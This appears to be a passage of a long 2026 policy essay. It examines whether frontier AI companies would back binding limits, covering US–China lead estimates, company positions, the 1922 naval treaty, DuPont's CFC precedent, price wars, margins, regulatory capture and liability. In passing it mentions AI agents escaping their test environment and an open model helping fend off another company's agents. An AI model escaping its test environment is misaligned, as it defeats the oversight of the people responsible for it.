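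The two indexes differ mainly in what they weigh. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. It did worse still in a US–UK government test of hacking ability, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

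Estimates from the autumn disagree just as much. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a state media article, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap had shrunk from 15% early in the year to about 3%. It also quotes a Tsinghua University dean who put the gap at two to three months. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

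| Date | Source | Measure | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch's combined index | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | A set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 on the longer trend |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch's combined index | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 on the longer trend |
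| October 2026 | China Daily, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | Difference in performance | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

A percentage lead on a test can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and the last few points can be the hardest to gain. A lead measured in months can also mislead, because the pace of progress changes. Between March 2023 and November 2025, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 28 points, or roughly 3.5 points every four months. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, which now amounts to 8 points. A four-month lead therefore represents about twice as much progress as it did in the earlier period.

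All these measures also compare only released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model at least six weeks before its April launch, and American companies have held back stronger models since. The real American lead is probably somewhat longer than the lead these measures show, although Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

### How much slowing a lead allows

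In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026) calls this the "China clause" in *The Race to What?*. The delay can't exceed the lead, however much the leader slows down. Suppose the United States is five months ahead and drops to half speed while China continues at full speed. The lead then lasts ten months, and American developers give up five months of progress in that time. At quarter speed, the lead lasts less than seven months, but they still give up five months of progress.

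None of the recent estimates gives the United States the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but a country that slows alone has to use up its lead. The United States can get that extra time only if its lead grows or China slows down too.

The usual estimates may understate the time available for a slowdown because they measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The time China would need to reach the current American level matters more. A projection by scaling01 has Chinese models matching Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. Chinese developers may also owe some of their speed to distillation, so they might slow down if American companies did. That could extend the time available to a year or more, but nobody has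 tested it.

Bauschard asks a more basic question about what the lead is in. One country could have the AI models that are best at mathematics while the other puts more AI into factories and drones. He thinks a lead matters for security when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by making one side's cyberattacks impossible to stop. If he is right, the large gap in hacking ability matters more to the China clause than a general index does.

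### Rank and position by company

Elon Musk is the best-known example of someone who asked for a limit while behind. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refused. He had incorporated xAI that same month, and it had no model yet. The pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while leaving xAI free to build up to GPT-4's level, and a company that is behind should prefer that kind of limit. But Musk's views on regulation changed much less than his position in the race. He had called for AI regulation since 2014, before he had any AI company, and in August 2024 he backed a California safety bill that would have applied to xAI.

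Anthropic, by contrast, did not ask for a pause in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI. Amodei now says a pause would have made little sense then because the models were too weak to learn much from. In June 2026, he asked for a US law that could block dangerous models. The Decoder notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 the same week. That model soon led the Artificial Analysis index. Tests and embedded evaluators are also rules that a leader should prefer. Karpf thinks Amodei still puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

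OpenAI's record fits the idea that leading companies can accept limits only while they are far ahead. In May 2023 it had the best model and asked for licensing and international inspection. By March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, it wanted lighter rules. However, an American administration opposed to AI regulation had taken office in the same month as DeepSeek's release, which could also explain the change.

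Meta and the Chinese developers have been behind for most of this period without asking for a ceiling. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments at home in December 2024. A company that expects to catch up by itself has little reason to want a ceiling, especially if it hopes to pass the leader.

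| Company and date | Rank at the time | Position on limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | First | Licensing and an international inspector |
| Musk, 2023 | New company without a model | A pause above GPT-4's level |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Tests and audits, but no pause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | At or near the front, with rivals close | Voluntary partnership with the government |
| Meta, 2025 | Behind the leaders | Refused the European code |
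| Anthropic, 2026 | At or near the front | Binding US law and pacing |
| Musk, 2026 | Behind the leaders | General support for Amodei's September plan |
| Chinese developers, 2024 to 2026 | Behind the American leaders | Voluntary commitments only |

These cases are too few to separate the effect of rank from everything else that changed. A company that asks for limits fits one prediction if it is ahead and the other if it is behind, so the request alone can't show which prediction is right. The year seems to predict companies' positions at least as well as rank does. Companies at several ranks called for limits in 2023 and again in 2026, when public concern was high, and fewer did in 2025. Companies also influence one another, as when Altman endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours.

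The content of the requests is slightly better evidence. The pause Musk asked for would have suited a newcomer, while the tests Amodei asked for suit a company in the lead. But a leading company might have asked for those tests sincerely.

### The China problem

Amodei called for stricter export controls as well as talks with China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese developers' remote use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

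The pairing follows from the China clause, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer. Anthropic has argued for the controls for some time. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power.

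Chinese officials and researchers saw a contradiction in the essay. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. State media chose these critics, so they may not represent Chinese developers. Still, the offer was unattractive because China would have had to slow down and stay behind.

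In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would give up the throttling in return for pacing.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from Amodei's approach. Suppose China's leaders value a race without chip controls at 60, a race under tight controls at 40, and a pacing deal that lifts the controls at 50. They would rather race if they faced no threat of controls, but would accept the deal to avoid racing under them. If the controls stayed in place even after a deal, however, the deal might be worth only 35 to them, and they would refuse it. Controls are therefore useful in bargaining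 only if Washington is willing both to impose and to remove them. Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries coordinate.

The threat may also be weaker than it looks, because it is harder to threaten a country with the loss of chips it is reluctant to buy. The Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, subject to a 25% tax. By May, The Washington Times reports, companies had not completed any sales, and the US commerce secretary said China's own policy was an obstacle. But Ahmed's article suggests that the remaining controls still hurt China.

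A threat could be dangerous if it were too convincing. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. The lead that Amodei sees as a cushion could look to China like a reason to act soon.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

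Relations between the governments were better than the reaction to Amodei's essay suggested. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both steps and said the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

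Neither step limits what a company may train. They follow an agreement of similar size from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Xi was also more cautious than Trump in September. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on the summit, contrasts Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about it. The country that is behind might be expected to sound more cautious, but such remarks commit China to little, and it did not offer to slow its own companies.

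The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before a September meeting on AI that talks need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It also thought key groups might not take pacing seriously until at least one government treated it as a priority or a real possibility. If so, companies could be waiting for governments while governments wait for evidence that their companies would cooperate.

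### The naval treaty of 1922

Beijing may not find Cold War arms control an encouraging precedent. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing, who was reminded that nuclear coordination with the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build and replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer match because it involved a leader about to lose its lead and a country that accepted a lower rank. Britain had the world's largest navy in 1921, but the United States was building a fleet that could overtake it within a few years. Britain had large war debts and could not easily afford to compete. Fearing that it would be overtaken, it accepted equality with the United States in battleships, a limit on their total tonnage, and a ten-year halt to most new construction.

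Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. It would have lost a building race with the United States, and in return for its agreement the Americans and British promised not to fortify more of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan accepted less than equality on these terms, which supports Salib's remedy. What happened later supports his warning about permanence. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

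Countries could check each other's compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Training runs are much easier to conceal. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed in building those instead, and AI developers might similarly turn to whatever a capability limit did not cover.

The companies that built the ships had different interests from the navies, because they earned money from the race whoever was ahead. Three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend a 1927 conference in Geneva on cruiser limits and work against an agreement. He probably made little difference, since the conference failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed. An AI company has more mixed interests than the shipbuilders did, because it sells the product that a treaty would limit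 but can also lose its business to a faster rival.

### Chip controls and subsidies instead of a treaty

One objection is that companies ask for help to win when their lead shrinks, and so far the evidence mostly supports it. In March 2025, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for relief from state laws. That October, it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers, partly because China was adding electricity capacity much faster. Two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations' interview with one of its fellows, discussed how the United States could keep its advantage.

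AI companies have good reason to prefer this kind of help. Export controls burden foreign developers and chip sellers such as Nvidia, and a subsidy pays the AI company directly. Both raise V0, what the company is worth without a rule, whereas a treaty restricts the company. Controls also have a respectable origin in safety work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the idea of governing AI by restricting hardware, which American policymakers increasingly aimed at China.

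But controls cannot stop an American company's agents from escaping their test environment, and they help preserve a lead only while they work. If they widen the gap, the China clause allows American companies to slow down under domestic law, without China. If the gap narrows, companies will probably ask for tighter controls first. A shrinking lead seems likely to produce support for a treaty only if Chinese models come close to parity despite the controls and American companies conclude that racing is too dangerous. By early December 2026, the measurements did not clearly show parity, and no American company had asked for a treaty in response to the narrowing gap.

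### DuPont's lead in 1986

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer when it endorsed a treaty, so it was not a trailing company trying to hold back a leader. But American producers had lost ground to foreign rivals after the US ban on CFC aerosols. A treaty would subject those rivals to some of the restrictions DuPont already faced at home.

No AI company has had a comparable experience yet. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and short, and there is no clear evidence that Chinese developers took customers because of them. A closer parallel would be a US pacing law that stayed in force while Chinese developers gained ground.

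The Montreal Protocol also treated market leaders better than a limit on AI capability might. The EPA divided the permitted American production among companies according to what each had made in 1986, so DuPont could keep its share of the remaining market. A limit on AI capability would instead let every rival catch up with the leader.

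## Cheap rival models and falling margins

A company can have the best model and still lose business if customers decide a cheaper one is good enough. When buyers see competing products as interchangeable, the product has become a commodity, and its price tends to fall toward the cost of making it. This had happened to the main CFCs by the 1980s, which made them easier for DuPont to give up. If it happens to AI models, frontier companies will have less to lose from a binding international rule. But DuPont also had something more profitable to sell once a rule took effect, and it isn't obvious what an AI company's equivalent would be.

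### How a model becomes a commodity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier company sells a model that answers customers' complaints. A thousand answers use $1 of computing, and the company charges $4 for them because no other model does the job as well. A few months later, a rival releases an open-weight model that is just as good at it. Cloud providers can run it without paying its developer, so they undercut one another until the price is about $1.20. Customers who can easily switch do. The frontier company cuts its price to $1.50 to keep the others, and its profit per thousand answers falls from $3 to 50 cents. It now has to sell six times as many answers to earn what it did before, and it may not have recovered the cost of training the model.

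Any of these steps can fail. The rival model may do well on tests but badly on a customer's work, or switching may cost more than it saves. Lower prices also attract new business. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) reports that the price war may hurt AI companies' margins but is raising demand.

In the simple model, shrinking profits lower V0, but this makes the treaty more attractive to the company only if the treaty protects it from the cheap models. Falling margins can also make a company more hostile to limits. Rivals match old models first, so a company can still charge a premium for a new model that does what no other can. The faster its old models lose their value, the more it depends on being ahead. A ceiling on capability would end that lead, because every company would soon be selling much the same product at commodity prices.

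### Prices in 2026

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. They charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists what the two companies charged over the summer.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
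|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $1.20 |

OpenAI charged the same for Sol, its best model on the list, as for the model before it, but cut the price of Luna, a small model for routine work, by 80% within five weeks of announcing it. Sol cost 5 times as much as Luna in June and 25 times as much by the end of July. A chart OpenAI published of quality against cost per task makes the reason for the cut fairly clear. Woolf points out that, at its old price, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

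Some competitors don't need to make money from their models. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell more chips.

By September the price war had reached the best models. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. The releases came about ten days after Amodei had called for pacing, so the two companies were competing harder for customers while publicly agreeing about slowing down.

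List prices are only a rough measure of what a given capability costs, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same task and large customers negotiate discounts. But list prices show where competition is strongest, which so far is in small models for routine work.

### Revenue and margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's results come from an updated share prospectus it filed on November 2. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The adjusted figures leave out some costs, which for Anthropic include stock-based pay and charitable charges.

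| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | About $2.2 billion profit | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | About $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss | −109% |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

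Before adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss is mostly not evidence of commoditization. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the program, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blamed the loss on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

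Cheap rivals probably had some effect. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3 to 4%. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, that money would have raised its adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%, close to where it had been. They would almost certainly have bought less, so the price cuts could explain at most this much of the fall. Nolan attributes the fall largely to the expensive computing capacity.

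OpenAI's margin improved despite price cuts that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from about $2.51 in the second. Much of that spending goes to research and new capacity, so the overall loss doesn't show whether OpenAI makes money on each sale.

Frontier margins are under pressure but have not collapsed. Anthropic's adjusted profit rose in dollars while its margin fell, and its revenue grew 47% in three months. It was also paying extra for capacity because it didn't have enough, whereas producers of a commodity more often have capacity to spare. Two quarters are too few to tell a trend from a temporary dip.

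Investors disagree about whether the margins will last. In PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but that the difficulty of switching does not fade in the same way. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had 54% of the enterprise market by the analyst's count. Many customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations, so a rival's new model does not easily displace it. However, the note predates the summer's price cuts, and the analyst warns that relying so heavily on coding is itself a risk.

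### American businesses and free Chinese models

Some customers had begun to object to their bills by early June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" and thought some open models were just as good.

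The best evidence that businesses do switch comes from an investigation by two U.S. House committees, whose Republican chairmen published the findings on November 20. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American models. The committees found no American open-weight model that matched them on both price and performance.

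IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers anything, so figures on AI spending leave out most of this use. American developers may be losing sales that no company's accounts record.

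These are mainly routine jobs that small models do well. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) adds coding to the list, which should worry Anthropic more. The third company in the investigation, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. But three companies are too few to show how much business American AI developers have lost.

The low prices may not last either. The chairmen write that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing allow leading Chinese developers to keep operating at a heavy loss. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, so a developer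 that started charging would probably keep some customers. If prices rose, the pressure on American margins would ease without a treaty.

### What an AI company could sell instead

A substitute for an AI company's present business would have to be something customers would pay for because of the rule. The leading companies would also need to be better placed than others to supply it, and they would need to foresee the demand before they supported the rule. DuPont could at least name the chemicals it expected to sell. AI has three main candidates, and none fits these conditions as well as those chemicals did.

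The most plausible AI counterpart to DuPont's safer chemicals is a certified or licensed model. If governments allowed only tested models on the market, customers would have to buy from companies whose models had passed. Large developers already have testing staff and, in Anthropic's case, embedded evaluators, and they could spread the cost of testing over more sales. A company with an approved model could charge more than cloud providers now charge to run a free model, at least until the free model passed too. The models already exist, but no US law requires a license to sell them. There is also little evidence that customers would voluntarily pay extra for a certified model, since the House investigation found that they chose on price, performance and flexibility. DuPont's customers were also unwilling to pay more for safer chemicals while CFCs were on sale.

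A license lets a company sell its next model once the model passes, so the company can stay ahead. It would be a poor substitute under a stricter rule that set a fixed ceiling, because there would be no next model to license and rivals would soon have certified models of the same quality. A national law would also create much of the demand for certified models by itself. A treaty would add foreign customers, who could otherwise keep using uncertified models.

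Companies could instead sell safety and verification services, such as audits, monitoring software, and ways of checking how data centers are used. A binding international rule would create demand for these services, because governments would not trust one another without them. But AI companies are badly placed to provide them, because few governments would let OpenAI inspect Anthropic, or an American developer inspect a Chinese one. The best-known outside evaluator, METR, is a small nonprofit.

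Karpf doubts that evaluators would remain independent even if they worked for someone else. If they earned far less than the engineers they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs at the AI company. If the company's own funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and thinks such monitoring works only when a government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A government that paid the evaluators itself would solve much of the problem, but the AI companies would then earn nothing from the service, and it is hard to see how the service could replace revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

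### Restrictions on open-weight models

The remaining candidate is a rule that removes open-weight competitors. It would immediately increase demand for the leaders' models, because Airbnb and DoorDash would need to replace the models they now run, and the leaders already sell replacements. The rule would protect the existing product rather than provide a substitute for it, but a company might value it, as DuPont valued new chemicals, for restoring a price that competition had driven down.

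In July, when Washington was discussing a ban on Chinese open models, companies under price pressure had a chance to ask for this kind of protection, but many did the reverse. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes an open letter in which nearly every major technology company urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign.

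Nvidia has a clear interest in open models, since every company that runs its own copy needs chips. Microsoft rents out computing and can earn money from both open and closed models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because only days after the letter it cut Luna's price by 80% to compete with an open-weight model. It may have thought a ban unlikely, in which case it gave up little by signing, or it may not have wanted to quarrel with Nvidia, which supplies its chips. Either way, price pressure had not yet led it to publicly ask for protection.

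Anthropic's refusal to sign looks more like support for restrictions, but a few days later Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using such models would not reduce the danger, because the people who would use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. According to the House chairmen, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn with a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack supports Amodei's argument, since barring American companies such as DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have prevented it.

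Amodei asked instead for stricter enforcement of export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such tests could still have much the same effect as a ban. A developer cannot stop people who download its model from removing the safeguards, which the chairmen say costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A capable open-weight model might therefore never pass a test that required its safeguards to stay in place. A test that measured only whether a model had dangerous abilities would also be harder on open models, because the developer of a closed model could fix a problem after release.

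Some people also defend open models on safety grounds. The AI Daily Brief relays one of the sharper objections to Amodei's argument, that an open Chinese model had just helped Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents. Washington also seems more interested in competing with Chinese open models than in getting rid of all open models. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American ones that companies can download and adapt. If that effort succeeded, frontier companies would face more cheap rivals, and a rule against Chinese models would do little to protect those companies' prices.

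### The charge of regulatory capture

White House adviser David Sacks used an argument about cost to support his charge of regulatory capture against the plan that Amodei published on November 30. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as calling the burdens "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell only one family of models. He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

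Suppose, for illustration, that tests, audits and embedded evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. Anthropic, which takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A developer with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The number of models also matters. Anthropic could pay once to assess a family of models that it sells to everyone, while DoorDash, which uses 25 families of Chinese models, might have to assess each one. Many businesses in that position would rent a model from Anthropic instead, even though the alternatives were still legal.

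Sacks opposes most AI regulation, but people who want more of it share his suspicion. Karpf wants the government to police AI companies much harder, yet he complains that Amodei asks only for rules that favor Anthropic, such as tests and audits it already carries out. In July the policy analyst Adam Thierer objected to two leading labs asking the government to seek worldwide limits on a whole industry. He also thought a global body would fail to constrain China and leave the United States more exposed.

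The usual reply is to regulate only above a size threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's June proposal also exempted models below a computing threshold, and OpenAI called for the same exemption in 2023. A company that adapts an existing model to answer its customers uses a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. If the law counts only the computing the company itself adds, nearly all the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect would be exempt.

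Others reply that small models can be dangerous and should not all be exempt. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates have long warned about models that people can download and strip of most safeguards. This weakens the case for a size threshold, because a rule that exempts small developers does not address the dangers of their models. The problem is growing as capable models get cheaper. In September an American frontier developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

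The capability thresholds Amodei prefers would deal with this, since a small developer whose model could do serious harm would have to meet the same standard as a large one. But they would bring back Sacks's problem for that developer, which would face the same costs as a large company with much less revenue. A government could reduce the burden by running the tests at public expense, as CAISI already does for some models. The developer would still have to pay for adequate safeguards, which it can't avoid if the danger is real.

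Thresholds also give less protection to a company that is growing into a serious rival. If a company with revenue of $500 million crosses the threshold and has to pay the same $50 million, it loses 10% of its revenue just as it begins to threaten the leaders. Sacks's charge is therefore most defensible when applied to future frontier companies, rather than to small businesses with custom models.

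Amodei's plan is some evidence that regulatory capture is not the main motive. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors could have asked just for audits, but he also asked for government power to halt internal training runs and for a wait before a new model can help develop the next. Both measures would most burden the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. The wait would cost a company that relies on its models for research much more than an auditor's fee. He might expect Congress to drop those two measures and keep the audits, though nothing he has said suggests it.

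### Spending commitments and the stock market

Companies that ask for limits have also promised to pay for enormous growth. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments lies outside that total. The stated commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. They are spread over many years, but Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if it grows much larger.

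In November, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on Nasdaq at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized revenue for the same quarter, and had put off a listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times. Both companies need to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sustainable, according to *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and OpenAI has already disappointed investors once. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the annualized revenue the company announced in October was $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

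A limit on capability would threaten the growth that these valuations assume. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out any pacing measures by Anthropic alone, other than embedded evaluators. This is consistent with Amodei's public statements, but it means that Anthropic is asking investors to fund the same process that he wants the government to slow down.

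Large debts can also change what shareholders want. Suppose a business is worth 100 with no rule, 90 under a treaty and 60 under a strict domestic law, before paying for its commitments. Its shareholders should prefer the treaty if the domestic law is more than 25% likely. If the company owes 80 in commitments, shareholders have 20 left with no rule and 10 under the treaty. Under the domestic law the company fails and they have nothing, but they don't have to cover the shortfall. They should now prefer the treaty only if the domestic law is more than 50% likely. A company with heavy commitments may therefore gamble on avoiding regulation altogether, because its creditors and suppliers would bear part of the loss.

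Some of the committed computing doesn't depend on new models. A company can use the same data centers to train models or to run existing ones for customers, and even a treaty like MIRI's would let it keep selling the models it has. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter, so it could probably use some of the capacity freed by a limit on training to serve customers. How much it could use would depend on how quickly cheap rival models caught up with those it could still sell.

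A shared limit might once have saved the companies money, since each buys computing capacity partly because the others do. But they have now signed contracts for that capacity and would have to pay even if a treaty stopped them from training larger models. This is a reason to expect their support for limits to become harder to get as these commitments grow.

Anthropic's leaders have more freedom than those of most listed companies to accept a limit that shareholders dislike. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. But Anthropic still owes computing bills to suppliers who have no duty to its mission.

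### DuPont's commodity and the missing substitute

Frontier AI companies in 2026 face some of the same pressures as DuPont's Freon division did. Foreign producers sell a cheaper or less restricted product, and large customers get discounts. But DuPont had excess capacity, and its prices had been flat for over a decade, while Anthropic's sales were growing faster than it could get the computing power to serve them.

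A treaty would not support AI prices the way one supported CFC prices. Maxwell and Briscoe remark that an outsider might have seen DuPont's proposed freeze as a way to prop up the price of a poorly performing product. When governments limit production of a chemical, it becomes scarce and the remaining producers can charge more. A limit on training new models would not make existing ones scarce, because businesses would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded and could copy them for almost nothing.

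The largest difference between the two cases is that AI companies have no close substitute for the product a rule would restrict. For DuPont, regulation could turn a commodity into a specialty with fewer competitors. A ceiling on AI capability would do the opposite, because it would give every rival time to match the leader's best model. The difference is less decisive on Parson's account, in which the threat of regulation mattered more to DuPont than the prospect of substitutes. But even on that account, DuPont was not risking most of its business on a rule that left it with nothing to sell instead. The closest thing AI companies have to a substitute is the licensed model, and they could get most of its benefit from a national law without a treaty.

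## Lawsuits, insurance and antitrust law

A license might also help a company in court. If a model causes harm after passing every test a government required, its developer can argue that it took reasonable care. A company that expects large liability claims may therefore favor binding rules. Antitrust law gives companies another reason to want them. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down risk a lawsuit for restraining competition, a risk they avoid if the law requires them to slow down.

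### How liability could favor a binding rule

In American courts, a company that obeyed a safety regulation can usually still be held liable, but its compliance is evidence that it took care. Some federal approvals protect a company more. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients cannot bring most state-law claims over the safety of a high-risk medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved.

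A treaty could cap damages, as treaties on nuclear power and oil tankers do. Insurers may also want a standard before they cover a risk at all. They set prices from past losses, but AI has few of these, and the models change every few months. A standard would help them decide which developers to cover. American fire insurers backed a testing laboratory for electrical equipment in the 1890s for much the same reason. They did not need a treaty to do this, though, and AI insurers might not need one either.

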